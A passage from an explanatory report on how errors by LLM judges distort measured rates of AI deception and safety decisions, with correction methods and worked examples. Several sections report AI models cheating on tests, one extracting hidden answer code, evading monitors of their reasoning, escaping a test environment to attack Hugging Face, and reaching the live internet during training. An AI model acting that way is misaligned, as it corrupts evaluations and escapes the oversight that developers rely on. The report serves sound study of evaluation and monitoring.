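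The correction formula may not work when a judge flags nothing. The gate for the food-ordering agent passed all 100 conversations despite 23 confirmed defects, so its true-positive and false-positive rates on that batch were both zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Flagging nothing is more informative when the judge does detect some failures. Suppose a judge never raises false alarms and flags none of 10,000 transcripts as deceptive. If its true-positive rate is 80%, the true rate of deception is probably below 0.04%. If its true-positive rate is 5%, that limit rises to 0.6%, or 60 transcripts.

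### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, doesn't require separate estimates of the two error rates. People label a random sample of transcripts, and the developer measures how far off the judge's overall rate is on that sample:

estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled transcripts − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose people read another 1,000 transcripts from the same source and find deception in 20, while the judge flags 45 of the 1,000. The estimate is 4.54% − (4.5% − 2.0%) = 2.04%. The calculation doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge can't produce an extreme estimate. If the judge flags nothing, the estimate is the rate that people found.

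A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled transcripts − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the labels, and is about 0.3 in the running example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, even the basic method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the material under study.

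The formulas give these margins for the running example, with 10,000 judged transcripts and 1,000 human labels.

| How the developer uses 1,000 labels | 95% margin on the true rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.5 points |
| Random sample, basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.2 points |
| Random sample, ignoring the judge | ±0.9 points |
| Random sample, PPI++ | ±0.8 points |
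| All 454 flagged transcripts and 546 random unflagged ones | ±0.6 points |

Ignoring the judge works better than either of the first two methods. False alarms outnumber deceptive transcripts, so the judge's verdicts add more noise than information unless PPI++ reduces their weight. Lee and colleagues calculated when their correction would beat human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judged transcripts. By their formula, a judge with the same error rate on positive and negative cases must be right about 85% of the time when half of the cases are positive, and more than 98% of the time when 2% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

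In the last row, people use the judge to decide which transcripts to read. They check every flagged transcript, which removes the false alarms, and estimate the misses from a sample of the unflagged ones. The margin is rough because 546 unflagged transcripts would contain only two or three misses on average. For a rare failure, though, this is probably a better use of a judge than using its verdicts as labels.

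Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. PPI++ produced 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. The conditions were unfavorable to Rogan-Gladen, because each estimate used only 41 to 49 human labels and the judges had a J of 0.14 to 0.46. By the standard formula, that many human labels alone would give an interval no wider than about 0.26. PPI++ therefore avoided the very wide intervals that a weak judge can cause, but the judge added little or no precision.

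Prediction-powered inference fails if the labelled sample has a different prevalence from the unlabelled data, as happens when the sample is a balanced validation set. On a set where half of the transcripts are deceptive, the running example's judge flags 41.5%, which is 8.5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 8.5 points to the reported 4.54% and give 13%, when the true rate is 2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 2%, because it takes only the judge's two error rates from the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues compared five methods in simulations where only prevalence differed between the labelled and unlabelled data, and found that only their own method stayed unbiased.

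The Rogan-Gladen correction also fails if the judge's true-positive rate falls because a new model deceives more subtly. Prediction-powered inference handles that change as long as people label a random sample of the new model's transcripts, so it is the better choice when a developer has such a sample. A developer who has only an older labelled set with extra failures added can use only the Rogan-Gladen correction, and has to assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

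### Rare failures

Even a very accurate judge can badly overstate how often a rare failure occurs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. One example in the paper assumes that 0.1% of views go to such content and that the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views. If the judge catches 90% of violations, then among a million views it flags 900 of the 1,000 violations and 999 views that broke no rule. More than half of its flags are wrong, and it reports a rate of 0.19%, nearly double the true one.

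In the running example, misses affect the number of flags much less than false positives do. Perfect recall would add 100 flags and missing half of the violations would remove 400, but raising the false-positive rate to 1% would add about 9,000. Pinterest therefore writes its judge's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally, and switches to the Rogan-Gladen correction once the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate. In the running example, the false-positive rate is about two-thirds of the reported rate.

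Measuring such a small false-positive rate takes many labels. With 1,000 harmless items, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise one false alarm on average, and the 95% interval for that rate would run from 0.02% to 0.56%. Given a reported rate of 0.19%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.19%, so a developer could say that the failure is rare but couldn't estimate its rate precisely.

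Judge errors also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. Suppose a developer halves a model's deception rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The running example's judge would report a fall from 3.08% to 3.04%, and the developer would need about three million transcripts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a perfect judge, about 47,000 per version would be enough.

Pinterest needs fewer labels because it uses scores from its existing safety models to sample risky content more often, then weights each sampled item to correct for the oversampling. This raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11. The same approach would give a developer more deceptive transcripts to label without distorting the estimate, but only if every transcript has some chance of selection. Pinterest also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until it has judged the same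 items again and had experts check the most influential ones. Dobi and colleagues note that the false positives are usually borderline content, so an inflated rate may still reflect something users dislike. A count of deception would need a separate category for borderline cases.

### Comparing two models

A developer might hope that judge errors cancel out when the same judge scores two models. They cancel only in part. If the error rates are the same for both models, subtracting one reported rate from the other leaves

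reported difference = J × true difference

Suppose one model deceives in 2% of transcripts and another in 0.5%. The judge in the running example reports 4.54% and 3.39%. The order is right, but the ratio between the rates falls from 4 to about 1.3, and the gap falls from 1.5 percentage points to 1.15. False alarms also add noise. With 1,000 transcripts per model, a perfect judge would usually reveal the difference, but this judge usually would not. It would almost certainly reveal the difference with 10,000 transcripts per model.

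The judge can rank two models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A deceives in 2% of transcripts, and the judge has its usual error rates on them. Model B deceives in 3%, but its measured style makes the judge less likely to flag its transcripts, which lowers the true-positive rate to 40% and the false-positive rate to 1%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
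| True rate | 2% | 3% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 80% | 40% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 3% | 1% |
| Reported rate | 4.54% | 2.17% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 2% | 3% |
| Corrected with model A's error rates | 2% | −1.1% |

Model B deceives 50% more often than model A, yet the judge reports less than half as much deception for model B as for model A. Correcting both results with error rates measured on model A makes the comparison less accurate, because model B then appears perfectly honest. The developer would have made the results worse by using a recognised correction, even though the error rates were measured accurately on model A.

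### Reusing one model's error rates

This mistake is tempting because labels are expensive. A developer that has measured its judge on one model would like to use the same error rates for the next, and the Rogan-Gladen correction seems to allow it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results. In the notation used here, if ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the new model's rates minus the old model's, and J belongs to the old model, the new model's corrected rate is off by

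(p × ΔTPR + (1 − p) × ΔFPR) / J

For model B, this is (0.03 × −0.40 + 0.97 × −0.02) / 0.77, or −4.1 points. The two-point gap in the false-positive rate contributes more than the 40-point gap in the true-positive rate because nearly all the transcripts are honest. A developer checking whether a judge works equally well on two models should therefore compare the false-positive rates first.

Fiedler studied the problem on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. He used a third of the questions as the validation set. On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

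| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen, Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 3 minus Qwen, Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges scored the worse model higher, and reusing Qwen's error rates roughly doubled or tripled the apparent gap. The 95% intervals for these wrong results excluded zero, so the results would have looked reliable. Using each model's own error rates removed this false confidence, but the intervals were more than 95 points wide. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead, probably because the validation questions happened to favour Gemma 3.

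The judges' true-positive rates explain most of the reversal. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4, as a judge, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct reasoning, so both judges may have wrongly rejected the same responses, perhaps because removing the final answer left too little reasoning to assess. The cause would then be the test format rather than bias against a model, but the effect on the comparison would be the same.

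Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with its interval. On biology, this check would have given a clear warning, since Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 and 0.38 when judging Qwen. But in mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Reusing Qwen's error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 or 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero, even though the two models were almost equally accurate. He therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for reusing one model's error rates for another.

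Comparing the two error rates separately would catch more problems than comparing J. On the engineering questions, the difference in Mistral Large's J between the two models could be due to chance. But Mistral Large wrongly accepted 36% of Gemma 3's faulty reasoning and 20% of Qwen's, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in J was smaller because Mistral Large also had a slightly higher true-positive rate for Gemma 3. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma 3 turned a true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8.

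Errors can also cancel by luck. On the law questions, Mistral Large had a J below 0.2 and greatly overstated both models' accuracy. Because it overstated them by similar amounts, the uncorrected difference was almost exactly right (+2.5 points against a true +2.6). A developer who checked only the difference would have trusted this judge.

These were small, fairly old models, and the judges had to assess reasoning without seeing an answer key. A current judge with a clear rubric would probably have a higher J, which would amplify errors in reused rates less. But Model B shows that a reversal is possible even with a J of 0.77. The check also requires labels from every model in the comparison, so reusing error rates saves much less labeling. Fiedler suggests that developers could reuse error rates once they have shown that these are stable for a particular judge and set of models, but a new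 model would fall outside that set.

### Comparing two prompts

The same problem arises when researchers compare one model's behaviour under two conditions, for example to find out whether user pressure makes it invent facts. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, about 180 films, cities and scientists that don't exist. In follow-up messages, Crayton asked the models to reconsider or pressed them in various ways. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response contained an unsupported claim, using fixed rules and passing ambiguous responses to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

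On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.92, which most researchers would accept, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt (one of 38 responses) to 33.3% under another (seven of 21). With so few false positives, Crayton's statistical test could not rule out equal rates for all six prompts. F1 also depended heavily on which responses he checked, and was 0.67 on another sample with extra difficult cases.

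To test the comparisons directly, he then took 300 pairings of a model with a question, 50 for each model, and collected responses to four follow-up messages for each pairing. Two other language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, labelled all 1,200 responses. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models made unsupported claims in response to the first message than to the second.

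| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You know this" against a neutral request to reconsider | +9.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| "You know this, it exists, don't hedge" against the neutral request | +11.3 | +7.0 | +10.7 |
| The same message against "assume it exists and answer directly" | −16.3 | −16.7 | −19.0 |

The scorer overstated the first effect by 7 points (95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8). With Mistral's labels, the interval for that effect included zero. A paper relying on the scorer might have reported that expressing confidence in a model makes it invent facts. The other two effects kept their direction. A single F1 score for the whole scorer could not have shown which of the three comparisons to trust.

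Crayton also tried the Rogan-Gladen correction, with separate error rates for each prompt. For the second comparison, it reduced the estimated effect from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval was wide, from −14.6 to +19.7, because he had only 48 labelled responses per prompt. He recommends instead labelling the same cases under both conditions and comparing the difference in the labels with the difference in the scorer's verdicts. The equivalent for safety tests is to run two models through the same scenarios and have people label both sets of transcripts. Crayton's own check took 2,400 ratings. A check of that size would cost far more with human raters, so it makes most sense for the few comparisons on which a conclusion depends.

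None of Crayton's labels came from people. The two models agreed on 95% of the responses, but they could share a mistake, such as labelling a confident description of an invented film harmless when the instruction was to assume the film exists. A tested model that obeys that instruction is arguably playing along rather than making an unsupported claim. The third comparison may therefore mix two kinds of behaviour, and it wouldn't measure pressure alone even with better labels.

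## How judge errors change safety decisions

When a judge misstates how often a model deceives, or ranks two models in the wrong order, the damage depends on what somebody does with the result. The argument that weak judges undermine safety decisions has four steps:

1. Developers base safety decisions partly on judges' verdicts.
2. The verdicts can contain large errors that all point the same way.
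3. The other evidence behind a decision may not reveal these errors.
4. Developers can therefore make wrong decisions that look well supported.

Developers' own documents show that they use judges' verdicts when making decisions. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, often includes such results among its main findings. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that decisions about whether a model is ready to launch, and with which safeguards, can depend on the quality of the tests, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns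 AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

It is less clear how much test results affect decisions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman comments that he doesn't expect companies' results to change their safeguards or release decisions much in practice. The Mythos 5.1 card describes a version of the model without the usual refusals that scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but Anthropic wanted to release the model and also decided which results counted. If Stein-Perlman is right, judge errors do less harm to decisions, but only because the tests offer less protection.

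Plenty of evidence shows that judges make large, one-sided errors. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, shows that judges can also err in opposite directions on the same human labels. ChatGPT's errors were more often false alarms than missed violations, while Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-language model Fanar erred mostly by missing violations. Fanar missed five to twenty violations for every false alarm, depending on the prompt, partly because its safety filter often refused to judge the bad answers. A developer with a fixed limit on violations could change whether a model passes just by choosing a different judge.

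The last two steps have less support. Models share blind spots, but developers also use evidence that doesn't come from judges. It follows from arithmetic that a wrong decision can look well supported, but there appears to be no documented case of this in a release decision.

### A release limit of 1%

Suppose a developer releases a model only if it deceives in at most 1% of transcripts, and compares the rate at which a judge flags transcripts directly with that limit. One judge catches only 20% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If a model deceives in 3% of transcripts, this judge flags about 0.7% of them all (0.20 × 3% + 0.001 × 97%), and the developer releases a model that deceives three times as often as the rule allows. The judge in the running example, however, flags 3% of the transcripts of a model that never deceives, so the developer blocks that model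 even though it meets the rule.

| True rate | Reported by the judge with rates of 20% and 0.1% | Reported by the judge with rates of 80% and 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 3% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

To correct for a judge's errors, the developer should compare its reported rate with the rate it would report for a model exactly at the limit. For the judge that misses most deception, the row for a true rate of 1% gives this adjusted limit as 0.3%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by substituting the original limit for the true rate in the reported-rate formula. With adjusted limits, this judge blocks the deceptive model (0.7% is above 0.3%), and the running example's judge passes the harmless one (3.0% is below 3.8%).

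The adjusted limit is uncertain because the developer has to estimate the two error rates from labelled transcripts. Feng and colleagues therefore lower it by a margin that keeps the chance of passing a model exactly at the original limit to about 5%. The margin is 1.645 times the square root of the bracketed sum in Lee and colleagues' variance formula, with the original limit in place of p and the adjusted limit in place of R. For the running example, with 10,000 judged transcripts and labels for 50 deceptive and 1,000 honest ones, the margin is 0.94 points, so the developer can release a model only if the judge flags less than 2.8% of its transcripts. But the judge flags about 3% of transcripts even from a model that never deceives, so such a model would fail more often than it passed. With labels for 10,000 honest transcripts instead of 1,000, it would pass about nine times out of ten.

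People could show the same thing by reading 300 randomly chosen transcripts from the new model. If they found no deception, the 95% upper limit on the deception rate would be 1%, by the rule of three. Feng and colleagues prove that a good enough judge gives a more powerful test than a small set of human labels alone, but their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, where false alarms matter much less than at 1%. Their guarantee also doesn't cover judge error rates measured on an older model.

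Published cheating rates are now low enough for judge errors to matter. The security company Gray Swan compared how often models cheated to get a higher score in 25 test scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Gray Swan reported 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a judge produced these figures, its false-positive rate on Astra can't have been much above 0.8%, or it would have flagged more, but it could have missed most of the cheating. If it caught only a fifth of Astra's cheating, a true rate of 4% would show up as 0.8%. Judge errors could therefore explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, though they are unlikely to explain the one between 4.1% and 62.8%.

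### When to act on one transcript

A reviewer who has to decide about a single transcript can use the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the transcript contains deception, F the cost of acting on an honest transcript, and M the cost of ignoring a deceptive one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F, and ignoring the transcript has an expected cost of P × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

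P > F / (F + M)

Suppose "acting" means reading the transcript, which takes 10 minutes, and the developer considers a missed deception as bad as losing 490 minutes. Reading is then worthwhile whenever P is above 10/(10 + 490), or 2%. In the running example, 35% of the transcripts the judge scores 7 or more are deceptive, so all of them are worth reading.

Reviewers should also read the transcripts that score 5 or 6. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 adds 24 deceptive transcripts and 882 honest ones, so 2.6% of the added transcripts are deceptive. Lowering it again to 3 adds 12 deceptive transcripts and 2,744 honest ones, so only 0.4% of those are deceptive. The decision about where to stop depends on the transcripts that the last step would add. The precision of all flags at a threshold of 3 is 5%, which seems acceptable only because it includes the high-scoring transcripts.

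A more drastic action needs stronger evidence. If wrongly suspending the agent is as bad as missing a deception, P has to be above 50% to justify suspension. A score of 9 or 10 is enough, since 65% of those flags are right, but a score of 7 or more is not enough on its own.

P also falls as the characteristic becomes rarer. If only 0.2% of a new model's transcripts were deceptive, P for a score of 5 or 6 would drop from 2.6% to about 0.3%, and reading those transcripts would no longer be worth the time. A team that keeps its old threshold as its models improve will spend a growing share of its time on false alarms.

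M is harder to set than F because misses vary so much in seriousness. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants errors in the work of medical agents, grades each error by the harm it could do, and reports misses in the most harmful group separately. A judge that misses 5% of all errors could be missing only trivial ones or half of the dangerous ones. When the judge flags nothing, the developer should be much less reassured in the second case.

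### Reviewers' time

The cost rule assumes that someone is available to read every transcript worth reading. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go beyond their instructions, a language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the total, which *StepShield* treats as a realistic base rate, and about 60% of the judge's alerts were right. A filter based on fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue runs but flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of its alerts were right, hardly better than the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random. At the running example's base rate of 2%, only about 26% of the judge's alerts would be right, and at 0.1%, fewer than 2% would be.

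*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated judges at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products for schools handle millions of messages a month. The judges flag problems such as mishandled student safety, sycophancy and cut-off answers, and a flag can lead to a software fix or a decision not to ship a change. In six months, they reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined each reported failure and did not corroborate 94% of them.

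The team changed 21 judges in three ways. It chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure. It softened the rubrics, for example by telling the judge to pass anything that was a matter of opinion. And it ran most judges up to three, four or five times on each case, reporting a failure only if every run found one. On 2,482 invented test cases, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
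| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted severe failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

An analyst would previously have opened about 167 flags to find one real failure and now opens about two. That is a very large reduction in work, even if the figures are generous. They may be, because the team checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, and it measured the new settings on the same cases it had used to choose them.

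The improvement is also less impressive for the failures that matter most. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 came from the two judges that check for malformed and cut-off answers. The other 19 judges raised 58 flags, and only 13 (22%) were correct. The four judges for critical failures, including student safety, raised about ten flags in total, far too few to measure their precision.

To check that the softer judges still caught serious problems, the team wrote 570 severe failures as test cases, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and the judges caught all of them. For the judge with 12 cases, the true detection rate for severe failures could still be as low as 73.5%. The larger limitation is that a person reviewed every test case and dropped the borderline ones, which a rule requiring unanimity is most likely to miss. If a judge flags a blatant failure 99% of the time, five independent runs will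 all flag it 95% of the time, but for a subtle failure that the judge flags 80% of the time, that figure falls to 33%. The judges could therefore catch every test case while the system missed two-thirds of such subtle failures.

Some rubrics also included an instruction to ignore a problem unless it dominated the answer. This may work for judging excessive praise, but a single lie can matter in an otherwise honest session. The team did not use that instruction for its critical judges. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the planted set doesn't measure recall over all real failures, and that the trade-off would be wrong for a system that moderates conversations in real time. MagicSchool has separate safeguards for that, so a developer without them should be more reluctant to copy the settings.

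### Three estimates from the same runs

Changing how some runs are counted can move a safety figure as much as a bad judge would. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

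| Treatment of runs in which Sol cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The three estimates differ because of a scoring choice, not a judge error, and would differ even if METR had identified every instance of cheating correctly. Counting cheating as failure measures what Sol achieves without cheating, but it probably understates Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives finding the answer key the same credit as doing days of work. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

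Whether cheating counts as failure or success affects how dangerous the model appears. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Counting it as success makes Sol's estimate more than 20 times as high. Even under the usual rule, any cheating that METR failed to notice would count as a success and push the estimate up, so a judge with poor recall could cause an error here, though METR reports none.

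METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That seems the right way to handle figures that depend so heavily on one rule. But those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so METR replaced its own measurement partly with evidence from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

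### What developers disclose about their judges

To adjust a published rate for judge error, a reader needs the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates on the model in question. Developers usually don't disclose these. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), for example, names its three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) and reports that each tested model received 1,086 scores, three for each of 362 transcripts. It gives 95% intervals for the averages and warns that the scores are mainly meaningful in relative terms, but it does not give the judges' error rates. The intervals would not show whether all three judges had missed the same half of the deception, because a shared error doesn't make the scores vary more.

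*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself to judge Mythos Preview's behaviour. Anthropic looked for signs that the model favoured itself and found none, but this check can't reveal problems that both judges miss.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received half as many serious flags as Sol. It also says in the system card that Astra's "monitorability" has decreased relative to Sol's, meaning that it is harder for a monitor to tell what the model is doing. Astra may well behave better, but the monitor could also be missing more of its misbehavior. If the two models misbehaved equally often and the monitor's true-positive rate fell from 80% to 40%, the number of correct flags would halve. Nothing shows that this happened, but a reader can't separate the two explanations without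 knowing the monitor's miss rate on each model.

Apollo Research (2026) is more open about its model-generated reference labels, and asks readers to treat its results as relative to those labels, not as absolute. Anthropic recommends similar openness in the November post. According to Ryan, it advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. Business Standard reports that the post also lists known faults of judges, such as rating an answer that contains harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning.

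Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should use a judge's miss rate to correct the reported figure rather than only publish the two together. Developers could easily do this in a system card, and readers could then see whether the corrected figure still supports the conclusion.

### The missing case

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer reversing a safety decision because an automated judge had been wrong. The nearest example is from MagicSchool, where the share of answers that passed one of its judges' checks for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day after a vendor upgraded the model behind that judge. The team spent time investigating and found that the measurement had changed, not the product. Rohlfs and colleagues do not report that the error led anyone to make a wrong decision.

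Other corrections had different causes or small effects. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on a web-research benchmark from 86.81% to 86.57% after a better check found 11 questions that the model had answered in unintended ways. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing survey response as negative, a mistake that did not involve a judge. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took the expected corrections into account, METR had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence. OpenAI did pause training runs in 2026, but after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, and it restarted the largest paused run once it had stricter safety and security requirements.

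The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that judge errors are harmless. People investigate when a judge wrongly reports a disaster, as MagicSchool did, but they have no reason to look when it wrongly reports that all is well. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies failures of deployed AI systems and attributes 10% of its labelled incidents to faulty evaluation. It describes this category as the most likely to be under-reported, because no alert goes off and users can't trace a problem back to a gap in the tests, and estimates that such failures take months to detect. Developers also rarely publish enough about their decisions for outsiders to notice one that went wrong, so there would probably be few documented cases even if errors were fairly common.

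### If people read the flagged cases

The most common defence of weak judges is that they only sort transcripts and people make the decisions. This arrangement can work well in monitoring. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the live case, because OpenAI already knew about that attack when it expanded the system.

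Human review of flagged transcripts removes false alarms, but it can't catch deception that the judge didn't flag. If people read the 300 transcripts that the running example's judge flags for a harmless model, they will find no deception, and the developer can release the model. In the earlier example of the model that deceives in 3% of transcripts, the judge with a true-positive rate of 20% flags about 70 out of 10,000, of which 60 are deceptive. Reviewers would throw out the ten or so false alarms, which would lower the measured rate of deception from 0.7% to 0.6% and make the model look safer than it did before review. The developer could truthfully say that people had checked every flag.

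Reviewers could prevent this by also reading 300 transcripts chosen at random from the 9,930 the judge didn't flag. Because 240 of those 9,930 are deceptive, the reviewers would find about seven, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand. Reading flagged cases deals with false alarms, but detecting a large miss rate also requires reading unflagged ones.

### If other evidence points the same way

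Developers use several sources of evidence rather than relying on one judge. The alignment assessment in one of Anthropic's system cards draws on reports from people who tried the model, automated monitoring of its use inside the company, a review of training data and the automated behavioural audit, and it includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic says that METR's outside testing of Claude Fable 5 was consistent with the company's own conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research.

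Combining checks helps a great deal when their misses are independent. If three checks each independently miss 20% of serious problems, only 0.8% of problems get past all three. But if none of the checks can detect a certain 10% of serious problems, at least 10% get through, however many checks of the same type the developer adds. Several of the sources on Anthropic's list involve language models reading transcripts, so they could all miss the same problems. Reports from pilot users and tests by an outside organisation are less likely to miss those problems too, though a person who uses a model for a week may not encounter a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions.

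More checks also give a harmless model more chances to fail. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that if three judges in sequence are each right 85% of the time, at least one of them will err in 39% of cases (1 − 0.85³). If any check can block a release, some of those errors will block harmless models. A developer under pressure to ship may respond by explaining away single failures, which weakens the protection the extra checks were supposed to add.

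Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, propose combining several weighted measures and calling in a person when the evaluators disagree about something critical. This is a sensible use of scarce human attention, but people also have to review a random sample of the cases on which the evaluators agree. The same applies to Google's advice to use several models.

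### If the judge only has to show a trend

A biased judge can still show whether a model is improving. If a model's true rate of deception falls from 3% to 1%, the running example's judge reports a fall from 5.3% to 3.8%. Both figures are too high, but the direction is right. A team can therefore reasonably use such a judge to compare versions during development, which fits Anthropic's advice to read Petri's scores relatively. The judge's scores don't help with a rule such as "at most 1%", which requires an accurate absolute figure.

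It also works only if nothing but the model's behaviour has changed. The fall from 97% to 11% at MagicSchool came from the judge. Changes to the test can also affect scores. In *Petri 2.0*, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic. The transcripts suggested a likely reason, which was that the new scenarios hid the opportunities for misbehaviour among routine material and some models overlooked them. Without reading the transcripts, the researchers could have mistaken the lower scores for better behaviour.

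The hardest case is a model that gets better at hiding what it does. According to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and that it performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. If the judges in those evaluations now miss more, the model's alignment could have worsened even though its scores barely changed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, because a company that notices open misbehaviour would probably also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

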